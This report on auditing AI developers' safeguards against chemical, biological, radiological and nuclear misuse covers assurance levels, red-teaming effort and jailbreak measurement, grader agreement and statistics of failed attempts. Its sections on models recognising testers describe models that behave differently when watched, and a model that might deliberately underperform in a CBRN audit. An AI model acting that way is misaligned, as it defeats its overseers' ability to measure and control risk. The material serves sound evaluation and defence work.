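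Internal test records let an auditor rerun a sample of the developer's tests and look for bad results left out of the system card. Incident reports show how safeguards have failed with real users. But the developer decides which records to hand over. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what is missing, as financial auditors may. They also want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly, so that time remains for testing.

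Interviews show whether staff follow the written procedure. For example, a policy may require the head of biosecurity to approve each launch, but that person may tell the auditor that the approval form arrived after the company had announced the date. The auditor needs to choose whom to interview, and to speak separately to people in the safety, security, policy and product teams so that it can check each account against the others.

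### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far people can rely on an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the model is. An auditor could therefore find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Main access | Duration | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
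| AAL-1, limited | Several versions through an API, with filters on and off; some documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings; test logs and decision records; interviews across departments | Months | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
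| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

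In an AAL-1 report, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with a certain kind of attack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The pre-release tests that METR and SecureBio have published look most like AAL-1.

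AAL-1 is too weak for a decision to release a model with CBRN risk. A determined attacker would put time and skill into getting help from the model, and AAL-1 can miss abilities that only skilled questioning brings out. The auditor would also have to trust the company's claim that its account monitoring works. AAL-2 addresses both problems, but it takes months, and developers often release a new model before such an audit could finish.

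An auditor could get round this by starting before the model exists. It could spend the year checking the release procedure, the company's test methods and how staff respond to suspicious accounts, and would then need perhaps three weeks with each finished model.

Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them, so an AAL-2 audit might have missed a fraud like PIP's. AAL-3 would be a better standard for a model that might help experts create a new kind of weapon, or for one whose weights the developer plans to publish. But a law requiring AAL-3 in 2027 might call for audits that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

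### Testing the version that customers will get

METR's observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later. METR (2026) notes that a later and much deeper assessment refers to the snapshot it tested as "Model 3 Early". Its conclusions may well hold for the finished model, but a CBRN auditor in that position would have to get a record of every change since the snapshot or test again.

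An audit's findings can become outdated when the developer changes the model or its setup. Further training can add abilities or weaken refusals. Even without more training, a developer might loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some customers' questions to a different model, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". In a revised system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic described a new version of one safeguard and deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the old one, because it no longer applied. That safeguard concerned AI development, not weapons, but an audit finding about a biological filter could go out of date just as quickly.

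A developer can also release one model as two products, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2. A favourable audit of Fable's filters would be almost no evidence that Mythos is safe, because Mythos's safety depends much more on how carefully Anthropic vets applicants.

An audit report should therefore identify the exact model, its safeguard settings, the tools it can use and the customers who will have access. It should also state which changes would invalidate the result. Brundage and colleagues accept that experts have not agreed on how big a change has to be before an auditor must look again. A workable rule would be to repeat every test after further training, but only the safeguard tests after a change to a filter. A new tool, such as laboratory software, could affect the results of both the safeguard tests and the other tests.

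The simplest protection is for the developer to stop changing the model and its safeguards when final testing begins, except to fix faults the auditor has found. The schedule should leave at least a week to test any such fix, because a rushed repair can break something else. After launch, the auditor could send the public product a secret set of questions and compare the pattern of answers with that of the audited version.

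### Models that recognise the tester

A model's answers can depend somewhat on who is asking, though testers usually assume they don't. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the non-profit lab Transluce, reported this in *User awareness in frontier models* in August 2026. They gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model a user's email address. A quarter of the identities were well-known people in AI, and another quarter had the same employers but invented names. The rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

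The average effects were small. With a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It also marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. It refused borderline requests about as often with either user.

A few people had much larger effects. Compared with its responses to an ordinary user, the model gave substantive help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 13 points less often when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. The largest effects among 280 people partly reflect chance. But Askell's effect on the model's confidence in its own behaviour was nearly eight standard deviations outside the normal range, and that confidence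 also fell in 22 of 24 models in a follow-up test.

Reading the model's reasoning won't reveal the problem, because the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned who the user was in less than 3% of their reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, did so in 30%.

None of this shows that any CBRN test result was wrong. Zhong and colleagues measured how confident the model was about hard problems, not how many it solved, so benchmark scores may not change. Even if they did, a shift of one or two points would not have moved GPT-6 Astra across any of OpenAI's four benchmark thresholds, since every score was more than eight points away. Tests of safeguards are more vulnerable, because if the model recognises a famous lead tester, the team could measure how it responds to that person rather than to an attacker.

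Auditors should test from ordinary-looking accounts and keep their names and employers out of any file the model can open. This won't always hide who they are, because models can identify some authors from their writing style. A stronger check is to ask the same few hundred questions under several identities, including that of an unknown member of the public, and report the range of results.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it doesn't know who is running the test. In automated audits of its models' behaviour, Anthropic scores how much this awareness affects their choices. Claude Mythos 5.2 had a high score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how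 much. In a CBRN audit, the danger would be a model that deliberately underperformed.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. The objection is serious for weapons risk, because the first bad sample from public use might be a real attack. Sampling a model's ordinary work inside the company before launch would be safer, though employees rarely ask it for what an attacker would.

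### Secret questions and cleared staff

A CBRN auditor's notes could contain both trade secrets and a usable weapons method. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean room" from company mergers, in which a small team studies confidential material in an isolated room or computer system. CBRN auditors could work on monitored laptops in a locked room, with a rule that the model's dangerous answers never leave it.

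The developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, or it could train its next model on the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

Secrecy can also exclude testers because of their nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a cybersecurity concern. The ban lasted until the end of the month, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An audit team that depended on a British virologist would have had to stop biological testing immediately. Auditors need a substitute for each essential specialist, and a law on CBRN audits should exempt vetted testers from such bans.

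Testing a model on classified nuclear questions requires a government partner. The best-known example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the partnership began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the work as a way to use Claude safely in top-secret settings.

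The NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. The NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have been harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool cleared.

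This is a good way to turn secret knowledge into a safeguard, but a private auditor could verify little of it. The auditor could test the classifier against the list of warning signs, but only someone with a clearance could judge whether the list was complete. Anthropic's account doesn't give the results of the year of red teaming, and it covers nuclear weapons, not radiological ones. The NNSA already works to secure radioactive sources, so it would be a natural partner for radiological tests.

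It is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Anthropic's models. Early in 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

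Relations have improved since then. Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reported an improvement in September, after a judge had sided with the company in its dispute with the military. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists an expanded agreement with the federal purchasing agency in October. But according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company was asking the full court that month to reconsider a ruling on its designation as a supply-chain risk. No public statement appears to confirm whether the nuclear testing continued, stopped or resumed.

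A dispute over autonomous weapons may therefore have interrupted a test of whether a model helps people build nuclear bombs. Congress could prevent this by requiring the NNSA to test every model above a set capability, whether or not the government buys from its developer. The agency may soon have somewhere to run these tests. In June 2026 it announced a cloud computing system for secret nuclear information, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA 2026). It described the system as part of a general modernisation, but a similar one could hold both a model and the classified questions used to test it.

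### Are there enough people?

A Chicago Tribune column argued in July 2026 that the Illinois Act requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist" (republished on an accountancy website as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*; Bramwell, 2026). That is fair if a profession needs a recognised qualification and a body that can expel its members. But biosecurity groups, accountants and security firms already do parts of this work, though few could do all of it.

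Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it lacks. A CBRN audit needs to mirror only the roles that affect weapons risk. Matching every role would make the team impractically large. A team of ten might have a lead auditor, two weapons specialists, two people skilled at drawing out a model's full capabilities, and a statistician. The other four would cover filters, account monitoring, information security and the company's release decisions.

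Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and each release needs this team for three weeks:

6 developers × 4 releases × 10 specialists × 3 weeks = 720 specialist-weeks

At 45 working weeks a year, that is 16 full-time people. But two weapons specialists can't cover all four domains. The table shows how many full-time people are needed if the team grows or the audit takes longer.

| Staffing for each release | People per release | Weeks | Specialist-weeks a year | Full-time people |
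|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team covers every domain | 10 | 3 | 720 | 16 |
| Eight shared specialists, plus two for each domain | 16 | 3 | 1,152 | 26 |
| A separate team of ten for each domain | 40 | 3 | 2,880 | 64 |
| Separate teams, with a longer audit | 40 | 12 | 11,520 | 256 |

The second row is the most sensible, because separate teams would interview the same engineers four times.

Four releases a year may be too low an estimate. METR published summaries of its tests on four Anthropic models between 9 June and 9 November 2026. Launches also overlap, and 16 people can staff only one team of ten at a time. If 24 three-week audits started at random times during the year, two or more would be under way about 40% of the time. Thirty people could staff three teams, which would be too few only about 5% of the time. Real launches tend to bunch, as when Anthropic and OpenAI released major models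 eight days apart in November 2026.

The shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle than money. At $1 million each, 24 AAL-2 audits would cost $24 million a year. According to Anthropic, it and the consulting firm Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. Even if that were their combined total, it would be at least $200 million a year, though it covers far more than weapons risk. Accenture can hire and train engineers fairly quickly, but a virologist takes many years to train, and the few who already know how to test AI models have many other job offers.

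Staffing looks more feasible with part-time specialists. Two specialists per weapon domain on each audit would require 144 specialist-weeks a year in each domain across the industry. If university and government scientists each gave six weeks a year, 24 people per domain would be enough. They would need vetting and training well before the first audit, and their employers would have to release them at short notice when a developer moved its launch date.

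## How to audit the safeguards against CBRN misuse

An audit team with the right versions of a model and enough specialists still has to decide which claims to test. "A person with no training in biology cannot get sustained help with making a known pathogen" is specific enough for testers to try to prove it wrong, while "Our safeguards are strong" is too vague to test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025. The guidance describes five steps for a developer evaluating safeguards against misuse: state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. An auditor can follow the same steps, checking the developer's work at each one and adding its own tests.

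### A claim that testers could prove wrong

AISI recommends turning usage rules into requirements for safeguards. Take watch repair as a harmless stand-in for a weapon. If a developer forbids customers to use its model for watch repair, the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also state which misusers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer's model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer claims that, with its safeguards in place, the expected harm from the model stays below a set threshold. The example defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt as one that takes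 more than two weeks.

Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so the auditor should ask the developer to add limits that testers can measure. For example, the developer might claim that a novice who spends 100 hours trying will get useful answers to no more than five of 100 harmful requests, that staff will suspend the account within a day, and that filters will wrongly block no more than one in 200 harmless biology questions. The developer needs to commit to these numbers before testing starts.

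The auditor should also record which users the claim does not cover. A model could meet every limit for novices and still help a trained biologist, or a novice who has stolen an approved researcher's password.

### The safeguards behind the claim

AISI's guidance covers system, access and maintenance safeguards. System safeguards keep users from getting harmful help from the model, access safeguards keep would-be misusers from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. The guidance leaves out protection against theft of the model, so a CBRN audit needs a separate security check.

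| Safeguard | Kind | How to test it alone | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | System | Switch off the filters and send harmful requests | Requests that look like ordinary research |
| Filters on questions and answers | System | Run labelled harmful and harmless text through them | Subjects that nobody taught them to recognise |
| Account monitoring and bans | Access | Open test accounts and time the response | A user who needs only one answer |
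| Identity checks and limits on access | Access | Submit invented applications | An approved customer who turns malicious |
| Repair of known weaknesses | Maintenance | Report a fault and time the repair | Weaknesses nobody has reported |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, also lists measures that keep a model from having dangerous knowledge, such as removing it from the training data. The Forum doesn't recommend any particular combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how well they resist new attacks.

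Removing knowledge matters most for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters or monitoring. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open protein models was effective and selective, but that further training might undo the effect. The auditor of an open model should therefore test both the original and a copy that has had further training.

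### Testing each safeguard alone, then all of them together

Testing safeguards separately shows how much each one contributes. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its filters off and found a lapse in the model's own refusals that the filters had hidden. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without filters or safety training, as well as versions as close as possible to the finished product.

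An auditor can't work out how often the whole system fails just by multiplying the failure rates of its separate safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and the model, tested without the filter, answers 10% of them. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, 0.5% of harmful requests get through both. But if the model answers every request that the filter misses, 5% get through. The auditor has to test the whole system to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

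Account bans are awkward to include in that test, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes three days on average, each ban adds three days to the first team's total. Experts have to estimate the effect of methods that testers can't legally try.

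The testers also need a reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, and barring them from owning shares in the developer. They would also give testers at least as much information about the safeguards as a real novice could find. Otherwise, a low success rate could mean the testers were unmotivated or badly informed.

### How many harmful requests get through

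The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's benchmark for this. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions. Models should refuse 249 of them no matter who asks, and another 149 unless the user is a verified researcher. The other 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects.

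Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models every question ten times. Refusal rates for the hazardous requests ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every open model refused fewer than half of them.

Auditors should report results by subject, because an average can hide a serious gap. One subject, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety, accounted for 42 to 45% of the hazardous questions that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models tested answered every question on that subject, so a developer shouldn't assume that a second model used as a filter will catch what the first one misses.

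Some developers now report BioTIER scores themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a refusal score of 64.6% for its model, the second highest of 13 models. In the larger study by Marshall and colleagues, at least 15 models scored above 64.6%, so a ranking depends heavily on which models the developer includes. The score itself is more useful than the ranking if the test conditions were the same.

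BioTIER has two limits as an audit test. It sends each question as a single message with no follow-up, so it doesn't measure what happens when someone keeps pressing the model after a refusal. Developers can also get the questions for their own tests, so they could tune a model to pass. An auditor should use BioTIER for comparison and keep a second set of questions secret.

### How much effort it takes to find a weakness

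A determined attacker won't give up after one refusal, so auditors also measure how long a skilled tester takes to get past the safeguards. AISI compared two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. According to Computer Weekly, the time rose from minutes to several hours.

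That is real progress, but several hours is not much for someone planning a project that takes months. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so an auditor who finds none should assume that one exists and the team ran out of time to find it.

Clymer and colleagues show how to turn effort into an estimate of risk. Let r be the number of answers an attacker needs, Q the number a day that the attacker could get and use without safeguards, and E(r) the time spent getting past the safeguards for all r answers. The total time is then:

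Time with safeguards = r ÷ Q + E(r)

Suppose a beginner needs 60 answers to rebuild a watch and can use three a day. Without safeguards, the rebuild takes 20 working days. If getting past the safeguards takes two working days per answer, the rebuild takes 20 + 120 = 140 working days.

The benefit of safeguards depends on how soon people give up. Suppose that, out of 100 beginners, 50 would stop after 30 days, 40 after 100 days and ten after 250 days. All 100 would last long enough to get their answers without safeguards, but only ten would with them. If someone published a weakness that cut the effort to an hour per answer, the safeguards would add only seven and a half working days, and all 100 could finish again.

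Clymer and colleagues call their full version a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It relies on experts' judgement to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon and how long they would keep trying. The auditor should check whether changing those estimates changes the conclusion. If halving the assumed effort pushes the risk over the developer's threshold, the conclusion isn't well supported.

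### How soon the developer notices

Monitoring only helps if someone acts on it before the attacker has finished. To measure the response time, the auditor can open ordinary-looking accounts, send requests that should raise an alarm, and record when the system flags each account, when a person reviews it and when the account loses access. The monitoring staff shouldn't know which accounts belong to the auditor.

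The auditor should report missed accounts separately from slow responses. If staff stop 16 of 20 test accounts within a day and never notice the other four, an average response time of "under a day" leaves out the most important result.

The developer also has to notice weaknesses that spread among users. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, the risk exceeds the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so one month is fast enough. That margin comes from example inputs, and they accept that their approach doesn't suit attacks that need only a few answers or a few days. An auditor assessing chemical risk shouldn't use a response time calculated for a long biological project.

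### How many harmless requests the safeguards block

Refusing every question about biology would prevent misuse but make a model useless to biologists. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most hazardous requests in BioTIER, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Most of the wrongly refused questions were close to dangerous subjects.

Stronger safeguards don't always make a model refuse more harmless questions. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its score on hazardous requests had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it still answered almost the same number of harmless questions.

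False alarms can also overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a model has a million conversations about biology a day, ten of them dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in 500 would be real. Reviewers who see so few real cases may start closing cases without reading them, so the auditor should check how much time they spend on each.

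### How experts grade a dangerous answer

An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be too vague or too inaccurate to help anyone. BioTIER counts any answer that contains the requested information as a failure, without checking whether the information is correct. For an audit, experts also need to judge how much the answer would help.

Clymer and colleagues score answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. The scale works well for comparing safeguards on one model but not for comparing models, because half of a very capable model's help could be more dangerous than all of a weak model's. Auditors should therefore also give each answer an absolute grade, such as "would not work", "would work for an expert" or "would work for a novice".

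To find out whether the grades depend on who gives them, at least two experts should grade the same answers independently. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading when most answers are harmless. Suppose two experts each call 20 of 100 answers dangerous and agree on 86 of the 100. If they had picked their 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

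κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in chemical and biological safety score 50 conversations for how well the safeguards held, and 50 answers for how much harm they could do. The specialists didn't know which model had produced each one. When they sorted the items into three categories, kappa was 0.71 for the conversations and 0.68 for the answers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

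For numerical scores, Jin and colleagues also used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation due to real differences between the items rather than to graders or chance. It was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. These are good results, but one expert was consistently stricter. On a 100-point harm scale, that expert averaged 36.3, while the others averaged 46.1 and 43.7. With a limit of 40 points, the verdict could depend on which expert the auditor hired.

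AI graders are much cheaper than experts. The three that Marshall and colleagues used agreed with each other on about 96% of answers, but graders can agree and still be wrong. Jin and colleagues found that their AI grader ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as the experts, but rated the safeguards 23.8 points higher on average. The gap was 40 points for the eight conversations that the grader itself called unsafe. It also rated the answers 18.4 points more harmful than the experts did. They therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. An auditor could use an AI grader to sort thousands of answers, but experts should decide whether the model has met a limit.

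### What 300 failed attempts can prove

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful help and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

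The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the true rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A 1% success rate is unsafe for a popular product. Ten thousand attempts would produce about 100 successes, and one attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even one success in the auditor's 300 attempts would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

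The same calculation applies to checks on an AI grader. Suppose it classifies 9,900 of 10,000 answers as refusals. If experts read a random 300 of those and find nothing dangerous, up to about 1% of the 9,900, or 99 answers, could still be dangerous.

### Why the calculation fails against an attacker who adapts

The 1% limit holds only if the 300 attempts are independent and are a fair sample of what attackers will try. Neither is likely to be true.

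Attempts by one team tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten approaches with 30 variations each, and that variations on the same approach usually succeed or fail together. Statisticians can correct for this by reducing the number of attempts. If the correlation between variations is 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth only about 19 independent ones:

300 ÷ (1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 19

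With 19 independent attempts and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14%, not 1%. Repeating a question many times causes the same problem. BioTIER's ten rounds of 398 hazardous questions produce 3,980 answers per model but cover only 398 questions.

Attackers also learn. Someone whose first 50 attempts fail may find out enough to make the next one work, so the chance of success rises over time. After one success, the attacker can reuse the method and share it. Clymer and colleagues' model assumes that misuse attempts are independent, and they accept that some of the model's assumptions are false. They also point out that many more people will look for weaknesses after release than before it.

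Suppose a model has one general weakness that takes an average of 1,000 hours to find. An audit team that searches for 200 hours has about an 18% chance of finding it. If members of the public search for a total of 10,000 hours, one of them will almost certainly find it, and everyone else can then copy the method. The success rate of attacks could rise from nearly zero to nearly 100% in a day without any change to the model.

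The auditor can reduce the problem by using testers with different backgrounds, counting approaches instead of attempts, and letting testers build on what they learn. The report should use wording such as "no success in 200 hours by six testers using 14 approaches" and give the 1% figure only for a random sample from a fixed set of questions. More people will try to get around the safeguards after release than any earlier test can include, so the auditor should examine how quickly the developer notices and fixes weaknesses as closely as the testers' success rate.

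### Checking the developer's own evidence

An auditor with three weeks can't repeat a year of the developer's tests, but the Frontier Model Forum describes ways for outsiders to check them. *Replication* means running some of the tests again, preferably those with surprising results or scores near a threshold. It can expose software or scoring errors, but it also reproduces the faults of a badly designed test. In a *methodology review*, the auditor looks for bad design, such as a test of general biology that the developer presents as a test of weapons knowledge, but can't catch mistakes made while running the test. In a *holistic review*, the auditor checks whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. A common error is to treat a failure to find weaknesses as proof that there are none.

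Reviewers who work only from documents can't tell how safeguards behave under attack, so the Forum lists adversarial testing as a separate kind of assessment. The Forum's members are AI developers, and it presents all these checks as options for companies to use where appropriate. A legally required audit should include adversarial testing for every model with CBRN risk and use the other methods to decide what the testers focus on.

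### Reporting faults and testing the repairs

Testers should report a serious fault to the developer the same day, through a secure channel that both sides set up in advance. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how government officials, lacking such a channel, passed on their concerns informally after Anthropic released Claude Fable. They feared that people could get around the model's safeguards and expose its hacking abilities.

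The developer then has to repair the weakness, not just block the example that exposed it. The auditor should retest with the original attack, with variations the developer hasn't seen, and with harmless questions on the same subject, in case the repair blocks those too. At least one retester should be new to the audit, because the original testers may keep returning to the approach that worked before.

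The count of failed attempts restarts after a substantial repair. If testers failed 250 times, found a weakness on the next attempt and failed 49 more times after the repair, they can't report 299 failures out of 300. They have tested the repaired system only 49 times, which puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 6%, even if the attempts were independent.

### Giving a graded opinion

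Financial auditors can approve a company's accounts, approve them with exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion if they lack evidence. A CBRN auditor could use similar grades.

| Opinion | When the auditor would give it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The safeguards met every limit in the claim, and no serious fault remains open |
| Supported with exceptions | The claim holds, except for products, customers or subjects that the auditor names |
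| Not supported | The safeguards missed a limit, or a tester got sustained help and the developer hasn't repaired the fault |
| No opinion | The auditor had too little access, time or expertise to judge |

Allowing auditors to give a grade of "no opinion" would stop a developer from getting a favourable report by restricting the auditors' access. If they graded each weapon domain separately, they might rate a model's biological safeguards "supported" but give its nuclear safeguards "no opinion" because nobody on the team had a security clearance.

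As with the Illinois audits, a developer could easily get an opinion of "supported" by claiming little, such as that its safeguards stop novices for ten minutes. The opinion should therefore include the claim and the measured results, so that whoever decides on the release can judge whether the claim was strict enough.

The audit opinion also needs an expiry date. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first test. The share of hazardous requests refused fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, and only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed about the same. An auditor who approved GPT-5.5's safeguards in May could have been badly wrong by July. Checks on the public product after launch should therefore be frequent, perhaps weekly.

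### What GovAI and AISI recommend

An auditor can't compare two developers' safeguards if each developer chooses its own tests and limits. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, makes seven recommendations to address this. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, how often their safeguards block harmless questions, how easily testers can get past the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do. They would judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model, since its protections may differ between platforms.

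GovAI also wants safeguards to get stronger as a model becomes more helpful to a weapon-maker, even within the same capability tier. This would close a gap, because Anthropic treats both a model that has just reached CB-1 and one close to CB-2 as CB-1 models, though the second needs much better protection. Developers would also have to report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. The last two recommendations are about giving vetted scientists access to capabilities that the public doesn't get.

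In October 2026, GovAI applied similar ideas to the EU AI Act in nine recommendations. Its priorities include evaluating biological risk where developers give trusted users special access, setting up processes to monitor and report incidents after release, and linking each capability threshold to a named response. GovAI presents the recommendations as ways to meet the general terms of the European Code of Practice, though some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

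| Question | AISI guidance | GovAI, June 2026 | GovAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement? | The developer, based on its own policies and commitments | Developers specify how requirements rise with biological uplift | Developers link capability thresholds to named responses |
| What evidence? | Red teaming, fixed question sets and automated tests | Shared benchmarks and standard reporting of robustness | Reports on safeguard performance and standard reporting of uplift |
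| Which version? | The system the developer plans to release | Each major way of offering the model | Trusted access as well as ordinary release |
| What happens after release? | Regular reassessment | Reassessment after new findings | Monitoring, escalation and incident reports |

AISI and GovAI both want evidence on how well safeguards hold up against people trying to get past them, and both expect developers to keep testing after release. They agree that a single test of a model's refusals isn't enough. The two GovAI reports share a lead author, Bhuvana Sudarshan, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than their agreement with AISI.

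The AISI and GovAI approaches differ mainly in how well they allow results to be compared. AISI's steps work for many kinds of misuse and let each developer define success, which makes them easy to adopt, but the results may not be comparable. GovAI's shared benchmarks would allow comparison, at the risk that developers improve their scores without making the model harder to misuse. An audit needs AISI's tailored claim to test the particular product and a common benchmark to show how the product compares with others.

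### What still has no standard

Neither AISI's nor GovAI's recommendations include a pass mark. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies the missing step as choosing measures and thresholds for a given level of risk, and offers the example by Clymer and colleagues as one way to do this. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several results into one rating of whether the protection is adequate against a particular kind of attacker. A combined rating would be easy to use in a law, but a good score on refusals could make up for poor monitoring unless each part also had a minimum score.

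According to GovAI's June report, current evaluations focus mainly on safeguards in the model and don't cover all the others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Auditors also lack an agreed unit for measuring testing effort. "Forty hours" means little unless the audit report describes the testers' skill, their tools and what they already knew about the safeguards.

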